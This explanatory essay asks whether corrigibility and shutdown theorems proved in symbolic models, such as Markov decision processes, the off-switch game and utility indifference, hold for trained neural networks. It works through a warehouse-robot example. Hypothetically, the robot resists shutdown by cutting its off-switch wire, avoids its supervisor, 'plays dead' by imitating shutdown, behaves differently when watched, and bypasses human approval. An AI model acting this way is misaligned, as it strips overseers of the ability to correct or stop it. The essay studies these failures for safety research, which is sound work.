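# Whether alignment properties proved in a symbolic model carry over to trained neural networks

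## What is proved in a symbolic model, and what does training change?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and accept correction when they do not. Some of this work uses mathematical proof. A researcher describes an agent and its surroundings explicitly, as equations, a program or a table, and proves a statement about them, for instance that the agent never disables its off switch. The description is called a symbolic model, and the statement is called the specification.

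The systems that companies deploy are instead neural networks, functions with a very large number of adjustable values (weights). Developers set the weights by gradient descent, a procedure that runs the network on some examples, scores how bad the outputs are, and works out which small change to each weight would lower the score. It makes those changes and repeats with new examples until the developers stop it. Nobody writes the resulting decision rule as code that a proof could analyze. A network trained to behave like a symbolic model is a learned implementation of that model, and a theorem that is true of the model may not hold for the network.

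### A robot with an off button

Most of the theorems concern Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step.

A warehouse robot, for example, might have three states. In *on*, it runs and its off button works. In *cut*, it runs but the button's wire has been cut, so nobody can stop it. In *off*, it stands still permanently. While *on*, the robot can deliver a box for a reward of 1, after which a supervisor presses the button with probability 0.1. It can instead cut the wire or press the button itself, and either action has a reward of 0. In *cut*, it delivers a box at every step. Entering *off* gives a one-time reward K, which is zero for now.

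A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, in each state. A policy's value is the sum of its expected rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds. With γ = 0.9, delivering forever with the wire cut is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so cutting the wire now is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Always delivering and leaving the button alone has a value V that satisfies V = 1 + 0.9(0.9V + 0.1K), which comes to 5.26 when K is zero. The optimal policy cuts the wire because there are no boxes to deliver in *off*, even though the rewards include no penalty for shutdown.

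An obvious repair is to pay the robot for being shut down:

| Payment K | Value of always delivering | Value of cutting the wire | Value of pressing its own button | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 9 | 0 | cut |
| 7 | 8.58 | 9 | 6.3 | cut |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | deliver |
| 13 | 11.42 | 9 | 11.7 | press |

The repair works only for payments between about 7.9 and 12.3. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved the same pattern for an agent that acts once, observes whether someone has pressed its button, and acts again. If the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent has an incentive to block the button, and if it is too high, an incentive to get the button pressed. (Utility indifference, the general form of the balance struck at K = 10, meets some of their conditions for a good solution and fails others.)

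### Corrigibility and myopia

Corrigibility, in the broad sense Soares and colleagues gave the word, means that an agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. For the narrower problem of the off button they set five conditions, which most later theorems take as their target:

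1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring the press about.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only in so far as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

Each of the original conditions is a requirement on the agent's utility function, the numerical objective that the agent maximises, and concerns what that function gives the agent reason to do. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates the first as "The agent willingly shuts down if the button is pressed", which is about behaviour. The second wording follows from the first if the agent does maximise the function, but whether a trained network does so is in doubt. Soares and colleagues called their own set-up a toy model and expected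 the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning to look nothing like it.

Myopia is a different safety property, in which an agent chooses actions only for their effects within a fixed short horizon. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the extreme case, an agent that maximises only the present step's reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a discount factor γ of 0. The warehouse robot then compares a reward of 1 for delivering with 0 for cutting or pressing, so it leaves the button alone whatever K is. With no shutdown payment, cutting becomes optimal only once γ exceeds about 0.76.

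A myopic robot would not use one step to fetch a trolley, even if the trolley doubled its deliveries afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add an overseer's judgement of an action's future usefulness to the immediate reward. They prove that their agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. They also say that the method removes an incentive from training but does not guarantee that the trained policy is free of multi-step schemes.

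### The form of a typical theorem

With K = 10, every optimal policy provably delivers boxes and leaves the button alone, whatever the probability that the supervisor presses it. If the supervisor presses the button, the robot moves to a state worth 10, and if not, it stays in a state where delivering is worth 10. Delivering is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 in either case, while the other two actions are worth 9. The margin is this gap of 1 between the permitted action and the forbidden ones.

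Published theorems tend to have the form "every optimal policy for this objective, in this class of environments, has property P." Nayebi combines five utilities, with weights that make deference to the human outrank truthfulness, caution and the task. He proves that "every optimal assistant policy" then meets the one-step versions of the shutdown conditions in an off-switch game, where a machine may act, wait for a human's decision or turn itself off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that every goal of a basic type has a corrigible version and that, under a stated condition, one of that version's optimal policies achieves the same value as the original. The theorem does not guarantee this for all of them, because optimal policies for the two goals may break ties differently.

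Other theorems cover many possible objectives at once. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Such theorems describe tendencies across possible goals and are "not facts about any fixed agent" (*The Veto Variable*, 2026). After a conference accepted the power-seeking paper in 2021, a warning was added to it that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced" from the policies that real training produces. The same warning applies to proofs that optimal policies are corrigible, since those proofs aren't about trained networks either.

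### From the theorem to a deployed network

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) states that "any mathematical proof is a proof inside a model only" and describes two ways to narrow the gap between model and reality. One is to move the model closer to reality, for example by replacing an ideal agent with a learning agent that fits in a real computer. The other is to move reality closer to the model by building the machine with enough safety factors that it keeps approximating its description in the model. For a neural network, the model and the real system can differ in at least six places.

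The environment model may be wrong. Suppose the real robot can cut the wire while carrying a box. Both choices are then worth 10, so some optimal policies cut the wire and the theorem fails. Soares and colleagues observe that the less an agent loses by manipulation, the more exactly the reward for shutdown has to match the value of carrying on. Errors also accumulate over time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. A policy proved safe in that model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*, which is 37 per cent when ε is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that a model's predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues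 answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world and that a model makes them explicit. This is a fair defence of having a model, but it does not show that any particular model is good enough.

The objective may be learned too. In the example, the payment K = 10 is an entry in a table, but developers often train a second network to estimate what people would reward. If that network estimates the payment at 7, the optimal policy is to cut the wire, and if it estimates 13, the optimal policy is to press the button. Some theorems, such as the informal one in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), assume that the AI correctly pursues the correct objective.

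Even with the right objective, training may stop short of the optimum. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, point out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. Near-optimality would not be enough either, because a high score is weak evidence about whether an agent will commit a rare forbidden act. With K = 10, a robot that cuts the wire with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise delivers has a value of 9.95, within about half a per cent of the best possible. Yet in roughly 9 per cent of runs it cuts the wire before the supervisor presses the button.

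A theorem covers every state in its model, while a training data set covers only some of them. Robustness, for example, requires that small changes in input produce only small changes in output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a network cannot learn this from data alone, because it concerns inputs outside the data. Researchers disagree about how much risk unvisited states pose. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function consistent with good performance in training, and derived that it will probably avoid shutdown in certain new situations. Thorstad (2026) rejects this assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that networks learn general features of situations, and that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to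 steal an albino one. His objection seems to defeat the equal-probability assumption, but it relies on how networks usually generalise, so it cannot restore a guarantee for every state. An agent could still competently pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

The network's inputs also may not mean what the symbols in the proof mean. The robot's theorem refers to a state called *on*, but a real controller receives camera pixels and voltages. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Their simplest example is an input that can only be "Yes" or "No", which engineers encode as 1.0 and 0.0. The network will also accept 0.97, which has no meaning in the original problem. Proving something about the whole program then takes three proofs: that the network has some numerical property, that this property still guarantees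 the right result once the encoding and decoding steps are included, and that the surrounding program is correct given that guarantee. Knowing the environment's rules exactly does not remove the problem. When a verified program reproduces those rules perfectly, the remaining error lies in the specification and in perception, according to *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026).

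The last problem is hardware. Proofs about networks usually treat the weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers round them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double-precision arithmetic with downward rounding, where 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0 but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in varying orders, so one set of weights can give different outputs on different machines or different runs. The deployed network is therefore a different mathematical object from the one in the proof, and doing the proof in exact arithmetic does not help unless the deployed network also computes exactly. For a robot with a margin of 1, ordinary rounding is probably the least serious of the six problems. It becomes serious when margins are tiny, or when an attacker designs a network to behave differently on particular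 hardware, which the paper shows is possible.

### Four routes

Researchers have tried to get from the proof to the network in four main ways, and each leaves different links open.

The most direct approach is to train a network on an objective that already has a theorem about it, such as the robot's rewards with K = 10. The proof then describes the training objective, and all six links still have to be established.

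A second route is distillation, in which the developer builds and verifies a symbolic agent, then trains a network to reproduce its outputs. The network no longer has to discover good behaviour from rewards, because the verified agent supplies the right answer in each example. The developer must then show that the network reproduces the agent's outputs accurately, including in situations the examples left out.

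Another approach is to prove properties of a symbolic safeguard instead of the network. In the warehouse, this might be a short program between the network and the motors that blocks any command that would cut the wire. The network's training then matters much less, but the safeguard still needs a correct model of which movements cut wires and accurate sensor readings of the wire's position.

The fourth route is to verify the trained network itself. In the standard form of the problem, as Cordeiro and colleagues give it, one proves that every input satisfying one condition produces an output satisfying another. Since the proof is about the finished weights, it holds regardless of whether training reached an optimum or what objective the network learned. The meaning of the inputs and the rounding of numbers still matter, and so does the environment if the specification mentions consequences.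 Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, one can verify relations between inputs and outputs but not between inputs and outcomes. Whether the supervisor can still switch the robot off is an outcome, so verifying it requires a world model.

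## When does a proof about one system hold for another?

A theorem about an abstract description of a system carries over to a more detailed version under an exact condition, which *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) states in terms of traces. A trace is one complete run, written as a sequence of states, and a system is the set of all its possible traces. The condition is that the detailed system refines the abstract one, meaning that every trace of the detailed system is also a trace of the abstract one.

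An abstract description of the warehouse robot might allow it to deliver a box or wait at each step, but never to cut the wire. A program that always delivers refines this description, as does one that alternates between delivering and waiting. We know that neither can cut the wire without inspecting the code again. "Never cuts the wire" is a trace property, which means that whether a trace has it doesn't depend on which other traces exist. If every trace of the abstract system has the property, and every trace of the program is also a trace of the abstract system, then every trace of the program has the property. The same argument covers properties about the future, such as "every shutdown request eventually gets a response".

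In 2009 the L4.verified project proved that the C code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, refines an abstract description of what the kernel should do. Murray and Sewell write in *Above and beyond* that a cynic would say the proof rules out only those bugs that are not already in the description or the C compiler.

Neural networks make the condition hard to meet for two reasons. First, refinement preserves properties stated in terms common to both systems, as *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) notes, so someone has to close the embedding gap between the network's inputs and the proof's symbols. Second, a single disallowed trace breaks refinement, however rare it is. A language model that picks its words at random gives almost every output some probability, so its set of traces includes almost every possible trace, and it refines only a description that rules out almost nothing.

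### Properties that compare runs

Even a perfect refinement can lose some properties. The standard example is a program that holds a secret bit and prints a public bit. The abstract description allows it to print 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A programmer implements this by printing the secret, which satisfies the description but reveals the secret.

| Secret | Output | Allowed by the description | Produced by the implementation |
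|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

Someone who sees the implementation print a 1 knows the secret, whereas a 1 from the abstract system could have accompanied either secret. The description allowed each of the implementation's runs, so the implementation is still a valid refinement. Secrecy depended on the two middle rows, which a refinement may delete. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), Jacob was among the first to show this problem, in 1989.

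Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of traces a hyperproperty. They show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if a set of traces satisfies the condition, so does every smaller set drawn from it. Observational determinism, a definition of secrecy, requires that any two traces that look alike to a public observer at the start also look alike afterwards. Only a pair of mismatched traces can violate it, and deleting traces never creates such a pair, so refinement preserves it. Generalised noninterference, a weaker definition, requires that for any two traces there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. Refinement can delete that third trace, so it doesn't always preserve this definition. The abstract system in the table satisfies only generalised noninterference.

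The remedy is for the description to leave fewer choices open to the program. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) shows that if the description requires a fair coin toss, a program that copies the secret no longer refines it. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues carried a proof of information-flow security down to the seL4 kernel's 8,830 lines of C. The version of noninterference they used still holds after refinement because it forbids any unexplained variation that a user could see.

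### Being watched, and influencing the button

The property "acts the same whether or not anyone is watching" has the same form as secrecy, where the secret is whether an observer is present and the output is the agent's action. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) classifies it as a property that takes a pair of runs to refute. The paper also proves that no finite number of runs can refute it with certainty when outputs are random and the same outputs are possible with and without an observer.

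Suppose a light shows the warehouse robot whether its supervisor is watching, and two aisles are equally good for deliveries. A robot that takes the left aisle when the light is on and the right aisle when it is off never cuts the wire and may be exactly optimal, but it behaves differently when watched. Theorems of the form "every optimal policy has property P" are permissive descriptions because they leave open how a policy chooses between equally good actions. Proving that every optimal policy leaves the button alone therefore doesn't prove that an optimal agent behaves the same whether or not it is watched.

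The analogy with secrecy seems sound here, but what counts as being watched needs careful definition. A robot should slow down near people, and the nearest person is often its supervisor, so it can have a legitimate reason to act differently when watched. Information security has a similar problem because some programs must reveal part of a secret to do their job. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) describes policies that permit stated exceptions, and a requirement on an agent would likewise have to list the legitimate reasons for acting differently. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) adds a complication for Markov decision processes, where the runs being compared may involve different choices of action. The requirement must therefore also specify which action-selection policies it covers.

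The property "does not act in order to influence the button" fits less well. One could test it by comparing two runs, one where the robot's actions can affect the button and one where they can't, and requiring the robot to make the same choice in both. But a trained network with fixed weights computes the same output from the same input. If nothing in its input reveals that the button has become independent of its actions, it passes trivially, even if training made it tend to keep supervisors away from the button. Stating the change in the input makes the test more meaningful, but the result then depends on how the network handles an unusual message.

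Two robots could also take the same actions in every condition even though only one of them calculates how each action affects the button. Clarkson and Schneider's framework can express this difference if each trace records the robots' internal states, but someone has to know what those states represent. If a developer can settle for "never cuts the wire and never presses the button", that requirement is a trace property and avoids these problems, but it doesn't protect against subtler influence, such as distracting the supervisor.

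Some properties that compare runs survive refinement. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) classifies robustness as a hyperproperty. A requirement that any two runs with similar inputs stay similar is subset-closed, meaning that if it holds for a set of runs, it holds for every subset. An exact refinement adds no runs, so it preserves this requirement.

### When the match is only approximate

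A trained network rarely refines anything exactly, so the transfer of a proof usually has to tolerate error. The simulation lemma bounds how much a policy's value can change when the description of the environment is slightly wrong. It compares two Markov decision processes with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and with rewards between 0 and 1. Let *r* be the largest difference between their rewards, and *p* the largest share of next-state probability that one process puts in a different place from the other. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original bound, which in this notation is

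*r*/(1 − γ) + γ*p*/(1 − γ)²

The left-hand term adds up the reward errors over a run. The other term has a square in it because a wrong transition can happen at any step and can spoil all the rewards that follow it.

Lobel and Parr show that this overcounts, since over a long run it misplaces more than all the probability there is. They track instead how much the two processes' predictions still overlap. At each step the overlap keeps at least a fraction 1 − *p* of its previous size, which leads to the bound

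1/(1 − γ) − (1 − *r*)/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

For example, suppose the robot with no shutdown payment follows the policy of always delivering. If the supervisor's chance of pressing the button after each delivery is 0.10 in the model but 0.11 in reality, then *r* is 0 and *p* is 0.01.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Actual change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
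| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 | 0.76 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 0.89 |

The actual changes are small because this robot soon gets switched off anyway, but no tighter general bound is possible. When γ is 0.9, a robot that delivers forever is worth 10, but one with a 0.01 chance of breaking down for good at each step is worth 9.17. The difference is exactly the 0.83 in the table. For agents that plan over a thousand steps, a one-percentage-point error can eliminate nine-tenths of the value, even under the best possible bound.

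The lemma is also about value, while most safety properties are about actions. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the inaccurate model loses at most twice the bound in the real environment. By the same reasoning, a permitted action is guaranteed to remain the best only if its margin over the forbidden actions is more than twice the bound, or 1.65 in the first row. In addition, *p* is a worst case over all states, whereas developers measure a learned model's error on their data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version that uses the error on the data but adds a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data.

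### Environments with different states

The simulation lemma requires both environments to have the same states. A bisimulation metric does not, because it measures how far apart two states are by what can happen from each of them. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state *s* in one environment and a state *s*′ in another as

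*d*(*s*, *s*′) = max over actions *a* of { |R₁(*s*, *a*) − R₂(*s*′, *a*)| + γW(P₁(*s*, *a*), P₂(*s*′, *a*)) }

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards in the two environments, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the next states. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between two states is *d* itself, so the definition is recursive. One computes *d* by setting every distance to zero, then applying the formula to all pairs of states repeatedly until the values converge. Two states are close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are also close.

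Tao and colleagues prove that the best achievable values from two states differ by at most the distance between those states. They also bound how far a policy falls short of the optimum when it moves to a new environment. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this shortfall is at most 20 times the largest distance between matched states, plus 19 times the policy's shortfall in the old environment. The bound held throughout their experiments on random environments of 20 states, but it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

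A more serious limit for trained networks is that the guarantee on values covers only optimal behaviour. *MICo* (2021) gives a counterexample in which two states' values under a non-optimal policy differ by more than the metric's bound. Tao and colleagues' variant of the metric applies to one fixed policy and averages over the actions that policy takes. It requires knowing the policy, so it is better suited to a finished network than to a theorem about every near-optimal agent.

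### A theorem about shutdown in a changed environment

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, apply a bisimulation metric to shutdown. They mark some states as safe, such as those where the agent has switched off or handed over control, and assume that an agent can never leave them. A policy is within ε of optimal if its value from every state is less than ε below the best possible. For their theorem, they assume an initial environment where every such policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average, from any starting state.

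They prove that there is then a threshold δ such that, in any new environment meeting two conditions, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches a safe state within N + 1 steps on average. The first condition is that every state in the new environment has a counterpart in the old one at a distance below δ, and vice versa. The second is that no unsafe state in the new environment lies within √δ of a safe one.

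The original warehouse robot does not meet the starting condition, because a robot in *cut* can never reach *off*. The theorem therefore excludes any environment in which an agent can permanently disable its off switch, which is the case people worry about most. The condition holds if a technician reconnects the wire with probability 0.2 at each step and the payment K is 10. Every policy within 0.5 of optimal then switches off within 23 steps on average, even if it starts with the wire cut. In a similar enough warehouse, every policy within 0.25 of optimal switches off within 24 steps on average.

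The proof pairs the states of the two environments so that a policy for the new one can also run in the old one. If the paired states are close enough, a policy within ε/2 of optimal in the new environment is within ε of optimal in the old, where it stops within N steps. The transition probabilities also differ so little that the average stopping time changes by at most one step. A smaller δ makes both the extra step and the gap between ε/2 and ε as small as one likes.

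The gap between safe and unsafe states is essential because, if an unsafe state were almost at distance zero from a safe one, sending the agent to the unsafe state instead would barely affect the metric. Gunter and colleagues use this to build a counterexample they call playing dead. They take an environment with a single shutdown state, in which the agent earns nothing, and add a state that resembles it. In the added state, one action keeps the agent there with probability 1 − δ and returns it to a rewarding state with probability δ. They then redirect every transition that led to the real shutdown state to this imitation.

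With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, the imitation is within about 0.01 of the real shutdown state, on a scale where the maximum distance is 1. An agent that uses the escape action lies still for 1,000 steps on average and then resumes its activities. However small δ is, no policy, nearly optimal or otherwise, ever shuts down, because nothing leads to the real shutdown state any more. The example therefore describes a faulty off switch as much as a deceptive agent. If both states were available, though, an optimal agent would deceive by choosing the imitation, which has a slightly higher value.

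Gunter and colleagues list several further limits. The threshold δ may be too small to cover any change of practical interest, and calculating the metric takes a lot of computation when there are many states. Stopping eventually is also a weak form of safety, because an agent could resist shutdown for a while and still satisfy the theorem. Adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every step would make any environment meet this standard. They consider near-optimal agents extremely unlikely for real-world goals, though perhaps achievable in constrained settings such as chess.

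### Language models and unintended goals

A separate theorem for language models involves neither rewards nor optimality. A state consists of an embedding (the list of numbers that one of the model's layers uses to represent its input) and facts about the world that the model cannot see. The actions are the words or word fragments that the model can output, and the policy is the model itself. Safety is now the probability of eventually reaching a safe state, so a small chance of failure no longer disqualifies the model.

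The size of a change in the environment has two parts. One is the total change in transition probabilities. The other is the total movement of the embeddings, multiplied by half the number of states and by a limit on how steeply the model's output can respond to its input. For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of safe states

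Here λ measures how slowly runs settle, and is close to 1 if the model can go on for a long time before it either shuts down or loses the chance to. With one safe state and λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.0001 lowers the probability of shutdown by at most about one percentage point. With λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100, and the same change could in principle remove the whole guarantee. The bound also multiplies any movement of the embeddings by the number of states, so it is likely to be useless for open-ended conversation, though it might be useful for a narrow task with few distinct situations.

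Gunter and colleagues state that their model of near-optimal agents does not avoid goal misgeneralisation. Their theorem applies only to an agent that is nearly optimal for a reward function someone can write down and compute with, no matter how similar the two environments are. It could cover an agent with an undesirable goal if that goal is known and favours shutdown, for example because the agent discounts the future heavily.

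The language-model bound requires no assumptions about goals, but it holds only if the inputs in testing and deployment have similar embeddings. Gunter and colleagues expect this condition to become harder to meet as models become more capable, because a model that can distinguish testing from deployment will represent the two differently. Developers can at least measure how far apart the embeddings are.

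## Do proofs of corrigibility survive small errors?

Whether a proof of corrigibility survives small errors depends on why the agent leaves its shutdown button alone. In some designs, the agent gains nothing by influencing the button because two values are exactly equal. Even a tiny error in either value can break that equality and give the agent a reason to interfere. In other designs, interfering scores worse than cooperating by some margin, so the result still holds if the errors are too small to close that margin.

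### Utility indifference

The best-known design of the exact kind is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and colleagues analysed in *Corrigibility*. The agent has one utility function for carrying on and another for shutting down. The designer adds a correction to the shutdown utility, equal to the agent's expected utility if nobody presses the button minus its expected utility if someone does, so that the two cases have the same expected utility. In the warehouse, the payment K = 10 is this correction.

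That robot had a margin of 1 only because cutting the wire or pressing the button meant one fewer delivery. A robot can also influence whether its button is pressed without losing a delivery. Suppose the robot can deliver through either of two equally short aisles. One passes the supervisor's desk, where the chance of a press is 0.2 per delivery. The other is out of sight, and nobody presses the button when the robot uses it.

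| Robot's estimate of K | Value of always passing the desk | Value of always staying out of sight | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 9.994 | 10 | avoid the supervisor |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | either |
| 10.01 | 10.006 | 10 | seek the supervisor |

An error of 0.01 is 0.1% of K, and it changes the robot's value by less than that. But an optimal policy chooses the action with the higher value no matter how small the difference is, so the robot that underestimates K avoids its supervisor on every trip.

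A symbolic agent can avoid this problem if it calculates the correction from the same value estimate that it uses to choose actions. An error then raises or lowers both sides equally and cancels out. A learned implementation is unlikely to be so consistent, because the correction might come from one network and the choice of action from another, and gradient descent does not guarantee that their estimates agree exactly.

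Indifference also has a flaw that exists even without errors. Nayebi objects that it gives an agent a reason to "manage the news" by arranging in advance to be switched off in bad situations. Suppose the warehouse has an even chance of flooding, which would reduce the value of carrying on from 10 to 0. If the robot arranges for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever the warehouse floods, the button stays unpressed only when there is no flood and carrying on is worth 10. The correction then makes the flooded cases worth 10 too, so the robot's expected utility rises from 5 to 10.

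Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about preferences over shutdown, which Thorstad restates. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the shutdown button is not pressed to what it expects if it is pressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. The theorem holds however weak the preference is. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself. A designer who wants a margin for error can drop that assumption and penalize the manipulation.

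### The off-switch game

A margin can also come from the agent's uncertainty about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but does not know exactly what that utility is. The robot can act without asking the human, wait for approval, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. The human knows whether the action is good.

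Suppose the warehouse robot is considering a new shelf layout that it estimates is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8, because the supervisor approves the layout if it is good and stops the robot if it is bad.

Waiting is better by 0.2, the expected harm that the supervisor prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

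The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99.9 per cent sure that the layout is good, waiting is worth only 0.001 more than acting. Human mistakes reduce this advantage further. If the supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, waiting is worth 0.8 − *q* in the original example, so the robot waits only if *q* is below 0.2. More generally, in this two-outcome version, a robot inclined to act will wait only if the supervisor's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. The 99.9 per cent confident robot would therefore bypass a supervisor who is wrong once in a hundred decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

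A robot can be right to ignore a poor supervisor. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a large red off switch. But the robot must rely on its own beliefs to judge whether it is in such a situation, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that the guarantee fails when the designer misspecifies the robot's prior (its beliefs before it sees any evidence) or its model of the reward. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* summarises the result. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the wider framework in which a robot learns a human's reward while trying to maximise it.

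For example, a designer might include speed and breakages in the reward model but forget about blocked fire exits, an omission that may look small in the code. The robot could then be certain that a layout that blocks an exit is worth +1. If it also believes that supervisors err 1 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.99 and acting is worth 1, so waiting loses its whole advantage and the robot bypasses the supervisor. Even if the supervisor pressed the button, the robot would not change its estimate of the layout, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

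### Nayebi's five utilities

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi instead builds the margin into the objective. The agent plays a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees the full state of the world and the agent can send messages. The table shows the five utilities, which Nayebi calls heads, with example weights.

| Head | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
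| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 12 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not | 8 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Caution | 0 if the action leaves a set of other possible objectives unaffected, down to −1 if not | 4 |
| Task | between −B and B | 1 |

With B = 1, the worst possible outcome of waiting includes a lie, maximum impact and a failed task, and scores 12 − 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. The best possible outcome of not waiting scores −12 + 6 + 1 = −5. Waiting is therefore better by at least 6 whatever else happens. The same comparison gives a margin of 6 for telling the truth and, if every impact incurs the full penalty of −1, a margin of 2 for avoiding impact. Writing α₁ to α₅ for the weights and *c* for the smallest non-zero impact penalty, the three margins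 are

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = |*c*|α₄ − 2Bα₅

All three must be positive, a requirement Nayebi calls the weight gaps. When it is met, every optimal policy waits, tells the truth and avoids impact, whatever the agent believes about the supervisor. This removes the weakness Carey found, but it also means the car would wait for the toddler's decision.

Nayebi describes the heads as lexicographic, meaning that a higher one always takes priority over a lower one. A commenter on Nayebi's post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* objected that an agent with truly lexicographic preferences would in practice consider only its first priority. Lower priorities matter only when options tie exactly on the higher ones, which almost never happens under uncertainty. Finite weights avoid this problem, but they work only while the task utility stays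 within its bound. If the task could be worth 2 instead of 1, the margin for caution would disappear, and at 4 so would the other two margins. Nayebi criticises an earlier proposal on the grounds that a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

### What the one-step bound allows

Nayebi then lets the agent be imperfect in two respects. The model error is the largest difference between the true weighted utility and the learned one, over all possible histories, where a history is the full record of a round. The control error is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best achievable expected utility. The theorem states that

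probability of failure ≤ C × (control error + 4 × model error), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃

The agent fails if it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. If it fails to wait with probability P, replacing those actions with waiting would gain at least 6P. A nearly optimal agent has little left to gain, so P must be small. The same reasoning limits the probabilities of lying and avoidable impact, and adding the three limits gives the theorem.

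In the example, C is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/2, or about 0.83. To keep failures below 1 per cent, the total error must be at most 0.012. Even with a perfect planner, the model error can be at most 0.003, on a utility that runs from −31 to 19. If a developer trains a network to estimate each head and the five errors can all point the same way, each head must be accurate to about 0.0001. Multiplying all the weights by ten does not help, because it multiplies the errors too. Even the best choice of weights relaxes the requirement by less than a factor of two.

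The factor of 4 is larger than it needs to be. Nayebi measures control error on the true utility, so control error already includes any loss from pursuing the wrong utility. A developer who doesn't know the true utility can only measure how well the policy does on the learned utility. If control error is defined on the learned utility, the same argument gives control error plus 2 × model error, which doubles the permitted model error to 0.006.

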